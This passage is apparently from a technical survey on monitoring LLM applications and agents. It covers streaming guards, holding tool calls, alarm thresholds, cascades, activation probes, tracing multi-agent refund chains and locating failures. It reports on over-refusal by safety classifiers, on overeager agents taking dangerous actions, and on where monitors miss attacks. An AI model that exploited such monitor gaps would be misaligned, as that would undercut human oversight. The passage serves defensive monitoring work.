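This formula assumes that the guard starts checking each token as soon as it appears. If the imaginary guard had to check every token in turn, it would fall steadily behind, and would have checked only 39 tokens by the time the model had written 100. The operator would have to run the guard less often, or hold the text and display it at the guard's pace. Averages can also mislead when the margin is small. At a ratio of 0.969, the guard has 0.3 milliseconds to spare per token, and network delay to a gateway in another building could easily use that up.

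Kavumba and colleagues also try to flag harmful responses earlier by predicting harm. To train their guard, StreamGuard, they had other models continue unfinished responses in 16 different ways. StreamGuard learned to predict the average harmfulness of the results from the unfinished response. It can therefore give a high score to "To build a bomb, first you must" before any instructions appear. Of the Qwen team's 813 unsafe responses, StreamGuard flagged 92.6% by the end of the first unsafe sentence and missed 4.9% entirely, compared with 89.9% and 7.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. The two guards had almost the same false-positive rate on a set of harmless responses that resemble harmful ones.

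### Guards inside the model server

An operator that runs its own model can build the guard into the software that generates the text. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) does this with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. Its guard learns what safe text looks like and flags text that differs too much from it. The guard runs in a part of vLLM that is mostly idle during generation and checks each response about every 20 tokens. It ends a flagged response by marking it as aborted.

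The checks added 1.5% to the generation time for 500 prompts and 6.0% for 5,000. Ganguly and colleagues used a very small, fast model, OPT-125M, to make it harder for the guard to keep up. A larger model would allow more time between checks but might leave less spare capacity on the same chip. The test measured only speed, not how well the guard judges unfinished responses. The guard works in batches and may postpone a check when too few responses are ready, so an operator that needs a firm limit on what users see would still have to hold the text until it is checked.

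*Kelp* (2025) adds a small component that reads the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the model computes each token. A monitor at the model boundary cannot use this method because it receives only text, and neither can a company that rents its models from a provider.

### Holding tool calls

If a guard flags a chat reply halfway through, the application can delete the text and apologise, although the customer may already have read some of it. Stopping the model does not reverse a refund that the harness has already issued, so the harness should hold a tool call until the model has finished writing it and the monitor has approved it.

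An incomplete tool call can also look different from the finished one. Providers can send a call's arguments in pieces, as they do with text. If the monitor has received only "38" of the refund amount, the full amount may be 380. The account number may not have arrived yet, and without it no check can detect that the refund is going to the customer's brother.

*Cordon* (2026) checks tool calls just before the agent's software starts the tool. By then the tool's name, arguments and destination are known, but no file has changed and no message has gone out. Cordon rejects calls whose effects cannot be described, or records them as violations.

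While a call is held, the shop's records may change or a retry may produce the same call again. *LEANGUARD* (2026) ties a user's confirmation to the exact call and the current version of the records, and accepts each confirmation only once. It also logs each approved call before the tool runs, so that the agent cannot repeat a one-time operation, such as a refund, while the outcome of the first attempt is unknown.

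Once a tool call is complete, the software can also convert it to a standard form before the guard reads it. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) rewrote agents' tool calls as shell commands, the typed instructions that coding agents often use, without changing what the calls did. The false-positive rates of four of five specialised guards rose by 21 to 47 percentage points on tasks from AgentDojo. Converting the commands back into ordinary tool calls removed the effect, but the researchers' own software had written the commands, and real ones would be harder to convert.

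The main drawback of holding calls is delay. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) reports that its guard took 1.57 seconds per tool call, while the agent itself took 3.75 seconds per step. Llama Guard 3 took 0.15 seconds but returned only a verdict, whereas the slower guard also gave a reason and, in uncertain cases, a question for the user. A customer waiting for a refund would hardly notice either delay, but an agent that makes hundreds of calls would take much longer to finish.

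*Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) describes an agent that saves time by starting safe tools before the user has finished giving the request. It holds tools with irreversible effects until the request is final and the model has finished revising its plan. The shop could look up order 4471 early and still hold the refund. The shop should not start every read-only tool early, however, because fetching a web page can leak data, just as loading an injected image can.

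## Alarm thresholds, false alarms and computing cost

Many detectors return a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold the operator sets. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

The right threshold depends on what an alarm does. The shop can tolerate many false alarms if each only adds a line to a log, but very few if each cancels a customer's refund. An operator can therefore set several thresholds on the same score, with stronger responses at higher scores.

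| Response | In the refund system | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The refund goes out and the finding stays in the log | Storage, and perhaps an analyst's time |
| Warn the model | The gateway tells model A that the email may contain a planted instruction | A few tokens, and possibly an overcautious summary |
| Refuse one action | The harness tells model B why it may not issue this refund | Another model call |
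| Ask a person | The refund waits for a supervisor | Staff time and a delay |
| Block | The gateway stops the call | The customer may get no reply |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that scans tool results and adds a warning if they resemble a prompt injection. A classifier then checks the riskier tool calls before they run. If it refuses one, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

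A provider can also pass a suspicious question to a less capable model. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes some questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it gave Fable 5's classifiers a larger "safety margin" than those of earlier models, so they block more harmless requests and miss fewer harmful ones.

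People who are often asked for permission get into the habit of approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. They worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Even so, the decline over a session is a good reason to ask people rarely.

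### Choosing a threshold

One way to choose a threshold is to weight each kind of error. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* for detectors of requests that seek help with cyberattacks. They gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks. They gave false alarms on harmless security questions less than half the weight of missed attacks, because they considered occasional mistakes there acceptable.

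Another way is to fix a limit on false alarms and choose the threshold that catches the most within it. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes this as

maximise R₁(t) subject to R₀(t) ≤ α

where t is the threshold, R₁ the detection rate, R₀ the false-alarm rate and α the limit.

Operators often can't tell from published results how a detector will perform under such a limit. Many papers report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. Gao tested a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 on AgentDojo, running each case ten times. With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm limit, the detector caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed an injection at least once.

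An operator also needs enough harmless examples to set the threshold. Suppose the shop takes the highest score among m unrelated harmless tasks as its threshold. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most α, it needs

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

For a 5% limit, m is 59 examples, and for a 0.1% limit it is 2,995. Several calls from the same task don't count as separate examples. The guarantee also assumes that future traffic resembles the sample. In Gao's AgentDojo test, thresholds meant to flag 10% of harmless cases flagged 19% to 20%.

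### When attacks are rare

Suppose a provider handles a million calls a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its monitor detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 90 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. Halving the false-positive rate increases that share to about 15%.

| | False-positive rate 0.1% | False-positive rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
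| True alarms per day | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms per day | About 1,000 | About 500 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 8% | 15% |
| Review time at three minutes per alarm | 55 hours | 30 hours |

The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of calls that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Better detection barely helps here, since catching all 100 malicious calls would raise the share only from 8% to 9%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that looks for intruders on computer networks.

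The share of malicious calls is often the least certain number in this calculation, because it depends on what the operator counts as malicious. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) puts it at roughly 8% of real chatbot queries. At that rate, about 99% of the first monitor's alarms would be correct. An operator looking only for planted instructions or weapons questions would probably find far fewer malicious calls.

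*StepShield* (2026) tests detectors on a set of cases, 8.1% of which involve a misbehaving agent. Its best detector catches 95.4% of the bad cases and flags 5.6% of the harmless ones, so the paper calculates that about 60% of that detector's alerts are real. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the provider's million calls would produce about 95 true alarms and 56,000 false ones.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven published evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. They calculated that if only 2% of sessions contained an attack, one detector with an AUROC of 0.879 would raise 12 false alerts for every true one. If the harmless sessions in the test were all ordinary, 11.7% of its alerts would be real, compared with 3.9% if they were all chosen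 to resemble attacks.

### False alarms over a whole task

An agent may make dozens of calls for one task, and a false alarm on any of them can interrupt it. The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of calls, as it does with repeated checks on a streamed reply. If errors are independent and each call has a false-positive rate of p, a harmless task with n calls has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of being flagged, or about 18% for 20 calls at a 1% rate.

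| False-positive rate per call | 5 calls | 20 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 64.2% | 99.4% |

Here too, errors are usually correlated, because the calls share much of their text. For example, if a customer writes "please ignore my previous email", the monitor may flag model A's call and then model B's, because the summary repeats the phrase. For 20 calls with a 1% error rate per call, the share of flagged tasks is between 1% and 20% by Gao's bounds. At the lower end, the monitor flags every call in a few tasks and none in the others. Fewer customers have trouble, but a retry won't help those who do.

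In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) measured how correlation between a detector's errors affects false alarms. One agent pressed another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret. He set the detector to flag 5% of calls in control runs, where nobody asked for the secret. Runs in which the agent kept refusing had a median of 23 calls. If errors were independent, about 69% of these runs would have had at least one alarm, but 59% did.

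That is still far too many if an alarm stops the agent. Raghav tried a stricter threshold that raised an alarm in only about one such run in twenty, but the share of leaking calls that the detector caught fell from 82% to 21%. An operator should set the limit per task if an alarm stops the task, and per call if it only sends that call for review.

### Two-stage cascades

Running a capable guard model on every call is expensive. A cascade reduces this cost by checking every call with a cheap first stage and sending only suspicious calls to a more capable second stage. The first stage can use a low alarm threshold because its alarms only trigger another check.

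Cunningham and colleagues built such a cascade to replace their single exchange classifier. The first-stage model cost about a third as much to run as the second and sent about 10% of traffic onward. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The first stage therefore accounts for about 77% of the total compute, even though its model uses less compute per use. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The updated second-stage model alone would have reduced compute by a factor of 3, so the cascade contributed a further factor of about 1.8. Testers found serious failures at about the same rate as before.

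A cascade that blocks a call only when both stages flag it raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks, since either stage can let an attack through. Anthropic measured this effect in Claude Code, where the second stage rereads the same material and reasons about it before answering.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tool calls blocked (10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
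| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases of an overeager agent) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% figure is imprecise because it represents only about nine actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to.

A second stage can also discard too many alerts. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model that reviewed security alerts closed about 90% of the false ones, but also between a third and a half of the alerts whose contents showed an attack.

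A second detector may add little if it reads the same input as the first. Raghav required a text monitor or classifier to agree with his original detector before stopping an agent. At the same limit on interrupted runs, the best pair caught 9 of 38 leaking runs, while the original detector alone caught 10. He recommends giving the second check different information, such as the agent's drafted reply.

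Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds in their first stage. The system passes prompts that score below the lower one, blocks those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so the saving is more certain than the improvement in accuracy.

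### First stages that read a model's activations

Because the first stage does most of a cascade's computation, making that stage more efficient offers the largest remaining saving. In both Anthropic's and Google's systems, the first stage that needs the least computation is a probe, a small classifier that reads the hidden states, or activations, of the model it protects. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

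The final system used a probe to check every exchange. For about 5.5% of traffic, it also ran a guard model and combined the two scores with nearly equal weights. It used an eighth as much compute as the earlier cascade and a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier. The combination also worked better than two guard models, probably because the probe and the guard model tended to make different mistakes.

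Probes can fail on text unlike their training data. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions. It missed 8.6% of short attacks, the same share as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a guard. But it missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, compared with 14% for Flash, and 42% of attacks that a model had rewritten as stories, compared with 21% for Flash. A simpler probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks inside very long prompts. These tests covered only inputs. Google has nevertheless put probes into the public versions of Gemini.

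Only a provider, or a company that runs an open model on its own hardware, can use a probe. The shop's gateway receives only text from a hosted model.

Without access to the model's activations, the shop may need more computation for monitoring but lose little information. Gao points out that a model computes its activations from its input, so in principle they contain no information that the full input lacks. A gateway may not see all of that input, however, such as text that the provider adds. In Raghav's tests with one model, a simple classifier based on word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.98 for the probe. A commercial text monitor not trained on the same examples scored only 0.75. All his scenarios followed one template, so a word-based classifier might do worse on varied traffic.

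A customer can also run an open guard model as a first stage. The smaller *HaloGuard 1.0* model has a false-positive rate of 4.3% on benchmarks. At that rate, it would flag about 43,000 of a million harmless calls, which could be acceptable if a second stage checks them, but not if the gateway blocks them. The rate on ordinary traffic might be much lower, since the benchmarks include harmless prompts that are easy to mistake for attacks.

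### What flag rates on live traffic show

Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the system already in use. The final system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the system Anthropic described in 2025.

This is a flag rate, which counts true and false alarms together. On the provider's million calls, 0.05% would be 500 flags. If 90 were real attacks, 410 would be false alarms, and the false-positive rate would be about 0.04%. Provided that attacks are rare, the false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.05%. Measuring it requires calls known to be harmless, which can come from a checked sample of live traffic or a test set with known answers. A test set gives the rate only for text similar to its own.

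A flag rate also doesn't measure how many attacks the system missed. Cunningham and colleagues tested that separately, and testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts.

The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% is also weak evidence for cascades or probes. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, which has separate input and output classifiers, and it refused only 0.073% of live traffic. The single exchange classifier refused 0.038%, less than the final system. Most of the drop therefore came from other changes, possibly in thresholds, training or traffic.

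Flag rates can also use different units. Forrester reports that Fable 5's safeguards divert questions to the weaker model in under 5% of sessions. Cunningham and colleagues' 0.05% is a rate per call, and at that rate about 5% of sessions with 100 independent calls would have at least one flag. Fortune (2026) gives Anthropic's estimate that a separate Fable 5 safeguard, which restricts help with developing advanced AI models, affects about 0.03% of traffic. Neither Fable 5 figure measures how many of the affected users had asked for something harmful.

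Anthropic reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, include a refusal. It calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work", but false alarms alone could produce that rate. At the 0.4% false-positive rate that Anthropic measured on its own staff's tool calls, a session with 26 independent harmless calls would have a 10% chance of at least one refusal. Gusto would have to check a sample of the refusals to find out how many were justified.

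The average refusal rate can also be low even when a model refuses many requests in one subject. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but only 56% when the testers counted its refusals as wrong answers. An operator should therefore measure false alarms separately for each kind of user. A pharmacy's help desk, for example, might get far more false alarms than a kettle shop's.

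## Linking the calls of a chain into one record

Suppose the customer bought the kettle for her office, and her email says, "My supervisor has approved sending it back." This time nobody is attacking the shop. Model A writes the summary, "Customer wants a refund on order 4471. Supervisor has approved." Model B takes "supervisor" to mean the shop's supervisor, finds the thirty-day policy satisfied and refunds £38. Model C confirms the refund. A month later, the shop's accountant asks why the shop paid the refund without an approval.

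Each call looks normal on its own. A's summary is brief but not false, B's decision follows from the summary and the policy, and C's reply matches B's decision. The fault is in the handoff from A to B, where the word "my" disappeared, and the accountant can find it only by reading the two calls together. That is hard if each model has its own log with thousands of entries a day. Matching entries by time is unreliable when many customers write at once, and matching by order number works only for entries that contain it.

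### The refund as a tree of spans

Tracing software joins a task's spans, the records of its single operations, into one record called a trace. Each span carries the trace's identifier, its own identifier and, unless it is the first, the identifier of its parent, which is the operation that started it. With full tracing, the refund might produce ten spans:

| Span | Operation | Parent |
|---|---|---|
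| 1 | Workflow: handle a refund request | None |
| 2 | Agent: summarise the email | 1 |
| 3 | Model call: A | 2 |
| 4 | Database query: order 4471 | 1 |
| 5 | Agent: decide on the refund | 1 |
| 6 | Model call: B, which returns a tool call | 5 |
| 7 | Tool: refund £38 | 5 |
| 8 | Model call: B, after the payment service's confirmation | 5 |
| 9 | Agent: write the reply | 1 |
| 10 | Model call: C | 9 |

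The accountant can start at the payment in span 7, go up to the workflow in span 1, and then go down to span 3, which leads to the original email if the shop stored the text. A gateway records the four spans that are model calls, but Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that planning, retrieval and tool work inside the application need their own recording code. The trace has ten spans in total.

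A conversation identifier connects separate traces. If the customer writes again the next day to ask when the money will arrive, her email starts a new trace with the same identifier. Honeycomb, which sells software for viewing traces, uses this identifier to group an agent's work and requires it on every span in the conversation.

### How identifiers travel

Inside one program, tracing software can track the current span by itself. Between programs, it has to send the identifiers with the request. The usual format is Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). According to DZone, its main field, traceparent, contains a version number, a 16-byte trace identifier, an 8-byte identifier for the parent span, and flags. If model B runs in a separate service, the identifiers reach it as follows.

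1. The shop's workflow creates a random trace identifier.
2. When the workflow calls B's service, it adds a traceparent header that contains the trace identifier and the identifier of the calling span.
3. B's service starts its own span with the same trace identifier and records the calling span as the parent.
4. Both programs send their finished spans to one store, which builds the tree from the identifiers.

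A companion format called Baggage carries other values. A Kubernetes proposal for agent networks recommends using it to pass along the ID of the user who delegated authority to the agent. Baggage can reach every later service in the chain, including other companies' services, so a customer's name and email address don't belong in it.

Tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) may need a different way to pass tracing fields, because an MCP client and server on the same machine can exchange messages through the programs' standard input and output, which have no headers. MCP therefore reserves names for these fields in a metadata section inside each message. Cole's *Meta Field Propagation Conventions* proposes the same for the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting programs to agents.

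Software doesn't always use these fields. According to Langfuse, MCP clients and servers produce separate traces by default. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* explains that the Ruby library passes the fields through unchanged but leaves developers to connect them to a tracing system. According to Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, version 2 of the MCP library it uses sends the identifiers without extra code.

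### The conventions for agents, workflows and tools

OpenTelemetry's conventions give these operations standard names. An agent's work on a task is called "invoke_agent", a run through a predefined series of steps is "invoke_workflow", and one run of a tool is "execute_tool". There are also names for planning and for creating an agent. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* distinguishes remote agents, whose spans have the kind "client", from agents inside the same program, whose spans can have the kind "internal". If a client span has nothing beneath it, the missing work probably happened on someone else's server.

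An MCP tool call could easily be recorded twice, once by the agent's recording code and once by the MCP client's. If the call issued a refund, an accountant reading the record might count two. Under the rule described in Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, the MCP software avoids this by adding its details to the existing tool span instead of creating another.

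The conventions are still unstable. Wang reports that the new repository for them had no official release by 21 August 2026. The workflow operation was added only in version 1.41, shortly before the move to that repository. OpenTelemetry's earlier page on agent spans lists neither workflows nor planning, while Honeycomb's guide lists workflows but not planning. OpenTelemetry (2026) explains that recording the spans also takes work for each agent framework, including finding places to attach the recording code, matching the framework's operations to the standard names, and keeping the code up to date. The shop should therefore store the version of the conventions with its traces and test whether a refund produces all ten spans.

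### Call, copy and influence

The workflow started both agents, so model A's agent is not the parent of model B's in the table of spans. The tree shows that A ran before B in the same task, but not that B's input included A's summary or that the summary led B to pay the refund. A full explanation of the refund needs three kinds of link.

| Link | What it connects | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
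| Call | An operation and the operation that started it | Trace and parent identifiers | The workflow started B's agent |
| Copy | A text and a later input that contains it | Content hashes or labels of origin | B's input contains A's summary |
| Influence | A source and the decision it changed | Repeated runs with and without the source | "Supervisor has approved" led B to pay |

Tracing standards provide call links. For a copy link, the monitor can compute a hash, a short value that is the same for identical texts and almost certainly different for different ones. If the hash of A's output matches the hash of one part of B's input, B received the summary word for word. The monitor has to hash each part separately because B's input also contains the policy and the order record. It should standardise spaces and line breaks before hashing, since a single extra space changes the hash.

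Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, use a looser match that survives some rewriting. Their software looks for numbers, identifiers and quoted phrases that recur in different steps of a trace. It ignores any that the task description already contains, and keeps only those that satisfy

ln(N/n) ≥ 1.4

where N is the number of records in the trace and n is the number that contain the item. An item therefore counts only if it appears in no more than about a quarter of the records. Order number 4471 would fail this test, because it appears almost everywhere in the refund and so says little about which text came from where. "Supervisor has approved" contains no number or identifier, so the rule would probably miss the one phrase that matters.

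Origin labels can survive a paraphrase if the application attaches them to each output. The safe rule is to give each output the labels of everything in its input, so B's decision carries the labels of the email, the order record and the policy. Munirathinam cites FIDES, a Microsoft Research system that labels inputs to models and tools for confidentiality and integrity. The label on the summary could then record that the text is private and that the shop shouldn't rely on it as proof of approval.

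The drawback is that labels accumulate, so by the time C writes its reply, the label lists nearly every source in the task. If the labels are complete, we can rule out any source that isn't listed, but some of the listed sources may have had no effect on the reply.

To measure influence, the shop would have to run B again. It could keep B's saved input, delete "Supervisor has approved", replace the payment service with a simulation, and compare

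influence = P(refund | full input) − P(refund | input without the sentence)

If B paid in 19 of 20 runs with the sentence and in 1 of 20 without it, the estimated influence would be 0.9. The test requires the same model version, which the provider may have withdrawn by the time the accountant asks. It can also fail when sources overlap. If the order record also contained a note of approval, B might still pay after the shop deleted either statement alone, so each would appear to have no influence.

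### How well people and models find the responsible step

Failure attribution is the search for the step that caused a failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a step as decisive if correcting it and rerunning everything after it would have made the task succeed. Several steps can meet this definition, so benchmarks usually take the earliest. In the refund case, A could have kept the word "my" in its summary, or B could have asked whose supervisor it was. A's summary is the earliest decisive step, but the shop might do better to change B.

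The newest results rely mainly on two benchmarks of failed runs with human labels. Who&When has 184 traces, of which 126 are short (8.7 steps on average) and 58 are longer and hand-crafted (51.6 steps). *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has 1,140 traces of coding, travel planning, web browsing and other work, with an average of 156 steps. In one trace, an agent mistakes a nightly hotel price for the price of two nights. Later checks correct a different error in the budget but not the hotel price.

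Luo and colleagues' method, CoLFA, works backwards from the end of the trace.

1. It keeps every step by the agent that produced the final result, which in the refund is C.
2. It finds the other agent that acted most recently, B, and keeps B's steps that handoffs or recurring content connect to the result.
3. It adds steps by any remaining agents, such as A, that connect directly to those already chosen.
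4. It gives a model these steps in detail, with a brief outline of the whole trace, and asks for the decisive one.

RCTA, the method from LongRCA Bench, first retrieves suspicious steps. It then compares them with earlier instructions from other agents to judge whether each step introduced the error or inherited it.

| Benchmark | Model that reads the trace | Method | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
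| Who&When, 184 traces | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Whole trace in one prompt | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| Who&When, 184 traces | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | CoLFA | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Who&When, 184 traces | GLM-5.3-Flash | CoLFA | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| LongRCA, 1,140 traces | GLM-5.3-Flash | Whole trace in one prompt | 37.8% | 1.1% |
| LongRCA, 1,140 traces | GLM-5.3-Flash | CoLFA | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| LongRCA, 1,140 traces | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | RCTA | 51.1% | 24.1% |
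| LongRCA-Mini, 200 traces | GPT-5.6 Sol | Whole trace in one prompt | 53.0% | 17.0% |
| LongRCA-Mini, 200 traces | GPT-5.6 Sol | RCTA | 64.5% | 30.0% |
| LongRCA-Mini, 200 traces | Kimi K3 | RCTA | 61.5% | 31.5% |

The Who&When scores overstate how well the models would do in a real investigation, because Luo and colleagues gave them the correct answer to each task, which an investigator often doesn't have. They did not do this on LongRCA. CoLFA beat every method they compared it with, but they did not include RCTA, which has a slightly higher published score on LongRCA with an older DeepSeek model.

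Linking the steps improves accuracy only moderately, and the larger benefit for an operator may be using fewer tokens. When Luo and colleagues gave GLM-5.3-Flash the full text of every LongRCA step instead of CoLFA's selection, accuracy fell from 23.6% to 19.3% and the number of tokens more than doubled.

Models identify the right agent much more often than the right step. Given the 58 hand-crafted traces in full, Claude Sonnet 5.5 identified the right agent in 62.1% of them and the right step in only 3.4%. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found the same pattern with the much older GPT-4o. It also notes that these traces involve only 5.7 agents on average, so a model can pick the right agent for the wrong reason. On LongRCA, always choosing the role most often blamed for each type of task would be right 40.3% of the time.

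People also have trouble locating the source of a failure. For LongRCA, 22 computer science students labelled the traces, and Zhang and colleagues compared 310 pairs of independent labels. The two students in a pair agreed on the role in 66.1% of cases and on the exact step in 40.3%. In 38.1%, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Experts later settled the disagreements and removed unclear cases. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had three people label each of 110 coding traces and dropped the 24 on which no two of them agreed. Benchmarks therefore leave out some of the hardest failures, which an operator still has to investigate.

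Strong models also disagree with one another. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 40 runs, including ten successful ones added as decoys. Its answer exactly matched GPT-5.5's on 19 runs and GPT-6.1 Sol's on 6. A human annotator and the models all put most of their labels at points where the agent's chance of success had already fallen or was not changing.

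A high score can also come from a quirk in the labels. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that always naming the last step was right in 67% to 96% of cases on its customer-service data. In most of these failures, the agent gave up early, and by convention the label goes at the point where it gave up. The researchers also replayed the runs to look for a change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer complete the task. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained one, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance. The rule would fail on most of LongRCA, where half the labelled steps come at least 48 steps before the end. Planted errors give more certain labels, but *BLADE* (2026) had to remove data that revealed where the errors were.

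An operator can reasonably use a model to decide which agent's calls to read first, but shouldn't change the system just because the model identified one step as faulty. Luo and colleagues have not yet tested whether correcting the steps that CoLFA identifies would make the tasks succeed.

### Where the chain of records breaks

All these methods need a complete trace, and a single program that fails to pass on the identifiers can split it. If a proxy between the workflow and B's service drops the traceparent header, B's service starts a new trace, and the store then holds two traces that both look complete. OpenObserve, another tracing vendor, describes how a request through six services can appear as one connected trace or six unrelated spans, depending only on whether the identifiers got through. Shared connections need particular care because one connection may carry requests from many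 traces. IBM's *OpenTelemetry Integration* explains that its gateway passes on trace identifiers in sessions outside its shared pool but treats pooled sessions differently.

Background jobs cause a similar break. Suppose B puts approved refunds in a queue and another program pays them overnight. The queue has to store each refund's trace identifiers, or the payments will be recorded as separate traces. If the program pays fifty refunds in one batch, the batch's span can have only one of their spans as its parent, so the program has to record the others as links.

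Shared memory can connect tasks that are weeks apart. If A saves "supervisor has approved returns" to a customer's file, B may read the note when the customer returns a toaster in the spring. The trace of that return will show that B read the note but not who wrote it. Each memory entry therefore needs a label of origin and the identifier of the trace that created it. Wang notes that the conventions now cover memory operations, which gives developers a standard place to record reads and writes.

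Sampling deliberately discards some records. If three services each keep a random 10% of their spans independently, all three will keep their part of a given refund only once in a thousand times. The flags in traceparent can carry one sampling decision to all three, which raises the chance to one in ten. Even then, a decision made at the start of a task may discard the trace of a payment that an accountant questions a month later. The shop could instead decide at the end of the task and keep every trace that contains a refund.

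An opaque agent shows only its requests and responses, so the shop cannot record the steps between them. Suppose the shop replaces B with a payment company's agent. The trace would have one span for the whole decision, with A's summary as input and a refund as output. The payment company might accept the shop's trace identifier but keep its own spans private. The shop could hash what it sent and perhaps repeat the request without the sentence about the supervisor, but it could not tell which records the agent had looked up or whether another model had made the decision.

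Missing records are easy to overlook. OpenTelemetry notes that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that a system has stopped reporting. The shop can check for gaps by comparing its traces with an independent list, such as the payment service's monthly statement. If a refund on the statement has no complete trace, at least one of its calls was not recorded or not linked to the others.

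## Checking what one model passes to the next

With a good trace, the shop's accountant can discover a month later that model A dropped the word "my" from the customer's email. A check that reads A's summary before B receives it could have found the mistake before the shop paid £38. A monitor at the model boundary already gets the summary twice, first as A's output and then as part of B's input.

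Handoffs need checks because B never receives the email, so it has little to indicate that the summary is wrong and no way to test it. An error in the summary can therefore lead B to a wrong decision even when its reasoning is sound.

### False figures in a chain of four models

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) follows false figures through a chain of four models that writes financial reports. The Researcher extracts figures from a company's official filings, the Analyst calculates changes and ratios, the Writer turns the results into a few hundred words of prose, and the Reviewer checks the report for consistency. Each later model receives only the previous model's text, so only the Researcher reads the filings.

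The 140 questions came from FinanceBench, a collection of questions with known answers about real filings. After the Researcher finished, a program altered two or three figures in its output for each question, 346 in all. It changed amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. In the paper's example, the Analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from a false figure for Boeing's costs, the Writer blames supply problems for the rise, and the Reviewer approves the analysis as sound.

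Two detectors checked the output of every stage. One was GPT-4o, acting as a judge, which looked for suspicious figures without being given the correct ones. The other was a simple program that compared the figures with the correct answers, the supporting passages and the Researcher's unaltered output.

| Output checked | Caught by the GPT-4o judge | Caught by comparison with reference figures | Caught by at least one |
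|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The judge's detection rate fell from 72.0% to 50.9%, mostly at the first two handoffs, where raw figures became calculations and then prose. The Reviewer had little effect.

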